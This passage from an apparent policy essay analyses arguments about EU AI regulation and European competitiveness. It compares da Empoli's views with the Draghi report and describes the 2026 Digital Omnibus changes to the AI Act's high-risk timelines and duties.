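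Other research attributes the problem to overlapping laws. SDA Bocconi's *Too much AI regulation?*, which describes Google-supported work, identifies limited access to data as the main obstacle to adopting AI and attributes it to the interaction between the GDPR, the AI Act and other data laws. SDA Bocconi (2026) adds poor data quality and barriers to moving data between services. Italy's official statistics point instead to a lack of skills. A firm with no trained staff may never get far enough to encounter a legal problem, so data law probably matters more to advanced users than to the small firms da Empoli worries about. Overall, the evidence supports his demand for clear rules more strongly than his warning about heavy regulation.

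Some small firms may even want the Act. At an event that I-Com held with Microsoft in July 2025, participants agreed that many small and medium-sized European firms were committed to complying with it and saw it as an effective way to level the playing field with large competitors. This was the opinion of a group that included a Commission official and an Italian diplomat, not a survey finding, but it is still awkward for the simplest version of da Empoli's argument. A common standard can protect a careful small firm from a larger rival that cuts corners, but it can also help the larger rival when, as with the saws, the small firm cannot spread the cost. At the same event, Vasco Pereira da Silva of Allied for Startups, a lobby group, called for rules that support technological progress instead of hindering it.

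### Other reasons for Europe's lag

Uuk and Tamkivi blame national bureaucracy. Starting a company in Estonia takes ten minutes online and about €200. In Belgium it costs more than €1,000 in notary fees and can take weeks, and in Italy or Greece it can take months. A company that expands across borders faces new administrative requirements in each country. They also cite the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who lists shallow and fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws, aversion to risk and a failure to attract global talent. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Tamkivi invests in European start-ups and would be unlikely to defend rules that hurt them, although these safeguards fall mainly on the giant companies those start-ups compete with.

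Their argument is strong for those safeguards, but it leaves out the high-risk systems that small European firms do sell. Silicon Continent describes an American entrepreneur whose software adapts lessons to each pupil and who will not enter the European market. The Act bans inferring pupils' emotions but allows the rest of such a product if the provider meets the high-risk duties, so the post overstates the law when it says the product "would soon be illegal". One entrepreneur's decision is weak evidence, but Meyers, who is far less hostile to the Act, also thinks that treating all AI that evaluates learning as high-risk is crude and could block valuable uses.

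Bonfiglioli (2025), in *L'Europa regola l'IA, ma la competitività nasce altrove*, reports a broader test based on American imports from 68 countries in 79 industries between 1999 and 2019. She and her colleagues ranked industries by the share of workers with skills in machine learning and data analysis. They found that four things helped countries export in the AI-intensive industries, such as computer services and finance: more graduates in science and engineering, better internet access, larger markets, and fewer restrictions on data flows and digital services. Italy, she writes, is weak on the first three.

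Bonfiglioli concludes that European regulation affects none of the four factors. Her fourth factor is in tension with that conclusion, and she concedes that Europe's restrictions on data may matter in industries that depend on it. The study also stops in 2019, before the AI Act and soon after the GDPR, and it measures exports, which are only loosely related to investment in AI start-ups. Still, it supports much of what da Empoli has asked for since 2020, above all training and European scale.

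Differences within the EU support the same conclusion. Ireland has a strong advantage in AI-intensive exports, and Danish firms are more than twice as likely as Italian firms to use AI, although all three countries apply the GDPR and the AI Act. Common rules cannot explain these differences unless national authorities enforce the rules very unevenly. The rules could still be holding back every member state by a similar amount.

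Energy matters to a narrower group. The industry association in The Parliament Magazine lists rising energy costs among its members' problems. Expensive electricity is a serious handicap for anyone who runs data centres, but it matters much less to a small firm that pays to use a chatbot.

Da Empoli's best reply to these rival explanations is that regulation makes the other obstacles worse. A fixed compliance cost is harder to cover when capital is scarce, and when countries interpret the same law differently, they further divide an already fragmented market. If the saw manufacturer could raise money easily and sell across 27 countries as simply as at home, it could spread its €100,000 over many more machines, and the camera might be worth building.

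## How does his argument compare with the Draghi report and the EU's simplification of its AI rules?

In September 2024 Mario Draghi published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, which he wrote at the European Commission's request. The report covers the whole European economy. On technology, Draghi argues that Europe invests too little in AI, that its young companies stay small, and that its rules add to their difficulties. Da Empoli had made much the same argument to the Italian Senate four years earlier.

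Searches of I-Com's site and the Italian press found no comment by da Empoli on the Draghi report or the Digital Omnibus, though he may well have made one. The similarities are not evidence that he influenced Draghi or agrees with him. I-Com signed the open letter that Meta coordinated about two weeks after the Draghi report came out, but the letter is the institute's position on regulation, not da Empoli's view of the report.

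### Diagnosis and causes

Draghi describes a gap of about ten to one between American and EU companies in funding for AI start-ups. American companies receive 61% of the worldwide total, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%, as ANSA (2024) reported. Da Empoli's figures for 2018 gave a ratio of 15 to one, but they covered only five countries, so Draghi's lower ratio does not show that Europe was catching up.

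Draghi sees two consequences of the gap. Europe's few developers of generative AI, such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, have to look abroad for capital, and whole industries could lose market share because they fail to exploit AI. The second consequence is close to da Empoli's worry about adoption, since a parts manufacturer that uses AI badly will lose customers wherever the software comes from.

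Da Empoli's account of the causes starts with the EU's division of powers, while Draghi gives more weight to a fragmented market and a shortage of capital for scale-ups. Draghi notes that about 30% of the "unicorns" founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad. The two accounts are compatible, because the market stays fragmented largely where governments have kept control of company law, tax and insolvency.

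Sources disagree on how much Draghi blames the AI Act. ANSA considered his remarks on the GDPR and the AI Act his most pointed criticism. In *L'Europa futura*, a critical reading of the report, Borghi (2024) objects that Draghi warns of overlaps among the EU's data laws but concentrates on the GDPR and mentions the AI Act only occasionally. Borghi is right about the balance, but Draghi does criticise the Act's extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, arguing that some leading models had already passed that threshold. This resembles da Empoli's 2023 complaint about rigid rules for foundation models.

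They differ more over privacy law. Da Empoli treated the GDPR mainly as the source of Europe's faith in the Brussels Effect, while Draghi sees it as a direct cost to companies that need data to train AI.

### Remedies and small firms

Draghi's proposals for AI development are more detailed than da Empoli's. Da Empoli had asked for large joint projects and "critical mass" without saying what the projects should be. Draghi wants the EU to expand its public supercomputers for AI training and open them further to start-ups. He also wants companies to pool data and build AI models for particular sectors, such as carmaking, energy and health care. For scale-ups, he proposes a new legal form, the "Innovative European Company", which would let a young firm operate under one set of rules across the EU.

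Unlike da Empoli, Draghi also estimates how much extra investment Europe needs, putting it at €750 billion to €800 billion a year for everything from energy to defence. The total doesn't specify how much should go to AI, but people can use it as a benchmark for judging governments.

Draghi is blunter than da Empoli about cloud computing. He thinks it is too late for Europe to build challengers to the big American providers, and he wants European suppliers to focus on services where security and control over data matter most. Da Empoli welcomed European suppliers conditionally, but left open what to do if they never matched the Americans.

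Da Empoli has more to offer than the Draghi report on adoption by small firms. The report's sector models would help companies that already have data to share and engineers to work on the models, but a workshop with 15 employees usually has neither. Da Empoli's local advice and training are meant for such firms. According to press coverage that I-Com collected, he said in June 2025 that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up more than 90% of Italian businesses, and the study he was presenting recommended strengthening the digital innovation hubs. At the same launch, Daniele Lombardo, a director of TeamSystem, called for simpler regulation, while the remarks newspapers quoted from da Empoli were about practical help for firms.

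Draghi has since put more emphasis on adoption too. In a speech at the Politecnico di Milano on 1 December 2025, he argued that the economic effect of AI depends on how quickly it spreads (Draghi, 2025). He tied this to public debt. A country with a shrinking population can live better without growing, he said, but a heavily indebted one cannot, because interest accumulates while the economy stands still, and governments end up having to choose between pensions and defence. Da Empoli's argument from Italy's stagnant productivity is similar. In *Draghi*, a newspaper report of the speech, Tremolada (2025) writes that the United States has produced 40 large AI models, China 15 and the EU three.

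### From a call for a pause to a new law

On 16 September 2025, Draghi and Ursula von der Leyen opened a conference on the follow-up to his report. The Commission had by then based most of its economic programme on the report. According to the European Commission's *High-level conference on competitiveness*, 90% of the main initiatives in its "competitiveness compass" of January 2025 came directly from Draghi. Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, said that each of the challenges he had described had grown more acute over the year. According to MLex's *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, ‘radical simplification’ of GDPR*, he called for "radical simplification" of the GDPR and a pause in the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. He wanted the pause to last until the drawbacks of those rules were better understood.

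Two months later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. In EU jargon, an "omnibus" is a law that amends several others at once. Manis (2026), in *Bilanciare competitività e tutele nel Digital Omnibus sull'Intelligenza artificiale*, presents the proposal as following from the Draghi report, and the timing is consistent with that. But the Commission also had a practical reason to act, because the technical standards were late.

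Standards matter because the AI Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, a provider must make a high-risk system accurate and robust, and a standard specifies what to test and how. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the law requires, and the authorities may disagree.

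The Commission therefore proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards and guidance were available, or by a final deadline for each group of systems at the latest. Those deadlines were December 2027 and August 2028, according to slides for a hearing at the Italian Chamber of Deputies, *Audizione del Direttore generale* (2026). In May 2026, Parliament and the national governments reached a compromise that replaced this condition with fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Both formally adopted the text in June, as Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, reported.

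The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

| High-risk AI systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | When standards and guidance are ready, December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
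| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | When standards and guidance are ready, August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The compromise made the Commission's latest possible dates the actual ones. Companies can now plan for a fixed date, but they no longer have the assurance that standards will exist before the duties begin. The regulation requires the Commission to have the supporting material ready "in due time", and the dates do not move if the material is late.

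### What changes for companies

Small companies get some relief beyond the extra time. The original Act let microenterprises (fewer than ten employees) set up a simplified quality management system. The new law extends this to all small and medium-sized enterprises (fewer than 250 employees). It also extends several other concessions to "small mid-caps", larger companies with fewer than 750 employees, so that a growing firm does not face the full rules as soon as it reaches 250 employees. Both groups get priority in any "regulatory sandbox" (a supervised setting for testing new systems) set up by the Commission's AI Office.

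Training is the subject closest to da Empoli's own programme, and the law now requires less of firms on it. The original Act required every company that provided or used AI to ensure that its staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now a company must take measures to support its staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a given level, and the Commission and national governments must support its efforts. This is closer to what da Empoli has asked for, since he wants the state to help small firms learn. But the law provides no money for it, and a firm that offered no training because it had nobody to organise a course is in much the same position as before.

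The bigger changes are for products, and they address his 2020 objection about goods that contain AI. First, the law narrows the term "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a product can count as high-risk. Software that only improves performance or convenience no longer risks being classed as a safety component just because it is part of a regulated machine, unless its failure would endanger people or property. Second, where product law already gives equivalent protection, the Commission can lift the overlapping duties in the AI Act, and it must specify the cases by 2 August 2027. Third, machinery leaves the Act's main system. The Commission will write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, and they are to apply by 2 August 2028.

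The manufacturer in the invented example, choosing between a light barrier and a camera for its saws, would now deal mainly with one law instead of two. The camera remains a safety component because its purpose is to protect workers' hands, and the new requirements must protect workers as well as the AI Act would have. The company can save on duplicated testing and paperwork. The camera becomes worth building if the €100,000 legal bill falls by more than a fifth. The EU's general target is to cut administrative costs for small and medium-sized firms by 35%, according to the *Audizione del Direttore generale*. A cut that large would give the manufacturer a profit of €15,000, but the target covers paperwork under all EU law, and nobody has shown that complying with the AI rules for machinery will become that much cheaper.

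The simplification does less to address da Empoli's other objections. The duties for general-purpose models, which he feared would be too rigid, remain in place. The Commission also keeps its power to add uses to the high-risk list, a power that replaced the open-ended clause he criticised in 2020. A company that sells hiring software still faces the same core duties on risk, data and human oversight, but they apply later.

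Enforcement becomes more uniform, but mostly for large companies. The AI Office will be the main supervisor for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It will have the same role for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model stays under national authorities.

The law also does not address investment, which has always been the first half of his argument. Il Sole 24 Ore acknowledges that small firms and start-ups want simpler rules, but calls the shortage of private investment and the dependence on foreign cloud and chip suppliers the real obstacles to Europe's strategic autonomy.

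### The separate proposal on data and privacy

The GDPR, Draghi's main target, is covered by a separate bill. The Commission published two proposals on the same day, one on the AI Act and another that would amend the GDPR, the rules on privacy in electronic communications, a cybersecurity directive and the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected devices (Coraggio and Elezi, 2025). The second would also repeal several laws and move the main provisions of one of them, the Data Governance Act, into the Data Act (Proietti, 2026). The second proposal was not part of the law adopted in July 2026. Proietti still described it as a legislative initiative in June, and its progress since then is unclear.

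This matters for da Empoli's argument because the evidence that EU law raises costs is better for the GDPR, whose reform is still pending, than for the AI Act, most of whose high-risk duties have never applied.

### Does simplification weaken rights?

The AI Act's original bans still apply under the new law, and legislators added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Parliament says in its press release, *AI Act* (2026), that the changes keep the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach. The left-wing newspaper Il manifesto was therefore wrong to declare, in a headline listed by the aggregator Zazoom as *Addio Ai Act l'omnibus del Parlamento europeo ha smantellato ogni protezione* (2026), that the law had dismantled every protection.

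A narrower criticism, that the delay leaves some people unprotected for longer, is harder to answer. Under the original timetable, someone unfairly rejected by hiring software in early 2027 would have been protected by the provider's legal duty to manage the risk of discrimination. That duty now starts 16 months later, and it may take much longer to reach some products. If a company lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the Act's cut-off date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and leave the design alone.

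Supporters can reply that duties without standards or working authorities do little to protect people in practice, and that the GDPR and anti-discrimination law apply in the meantime. This reply is good for products, because the law allows the Commission to remove an overlapping duty only if the overall level of protection stays the same. It is weaker for hiring, credit and education, because existing law lets a rejected applicant complain afterwards, while the AI Act was meant to make the provider look for bias beforehand. The new law makes that search easier by letting more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect discrimination when no other data will do. Giving up some privacy for some equality is reasonable here because the conditions are strict and include deleting the data after use.

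Other critics think the EU changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU only gained time. She is too harsh about machinery, where the legal route has changed, but broadly right about stand-alone systems. A rule that is too burdensome in 2026 will be just as burdensome in December 2027 unless someone uses the delay to find out what it costs. Draghi asked for a pause for roughly that purpose, but the EU said it delayed the rules because standards were missing.

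### Does repeated change create uncertainty?

Changing a law days before it takes effect puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage. A company that had prepared for August 2026 spent its money up to 16 months before a competitor that waited, and more companies will wait the next time the EU sets a deadline. When I-Com signed the open letter in 2024, it complained about inconsistent regulatory decisions, and a last-minute delay does little to address that complaint.

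Defenders of the delay reply that keeping the old date would have been worse, because companies would have had to pay for compliance without knowing what it required, and some would have paid again when the standards arrived. EFAMA, which represents European fund managers, welcomed the proposed delay. The final law gives firm dates, which the proposal did not. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the law as a broad pause.

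The reply holds only if the new dates do not change. According to Proietti, the Commission has described the wider package as a "first step" in a longer simplification process, so companies have some reason to expect more changes. Its guidance on how to monitor a high-risk system after sale is not due until 2 September 2027. If the Commission publishes it that day, a small maker of hiring software will have three months to read it, build the monitoring and train its staff before the duties begin.
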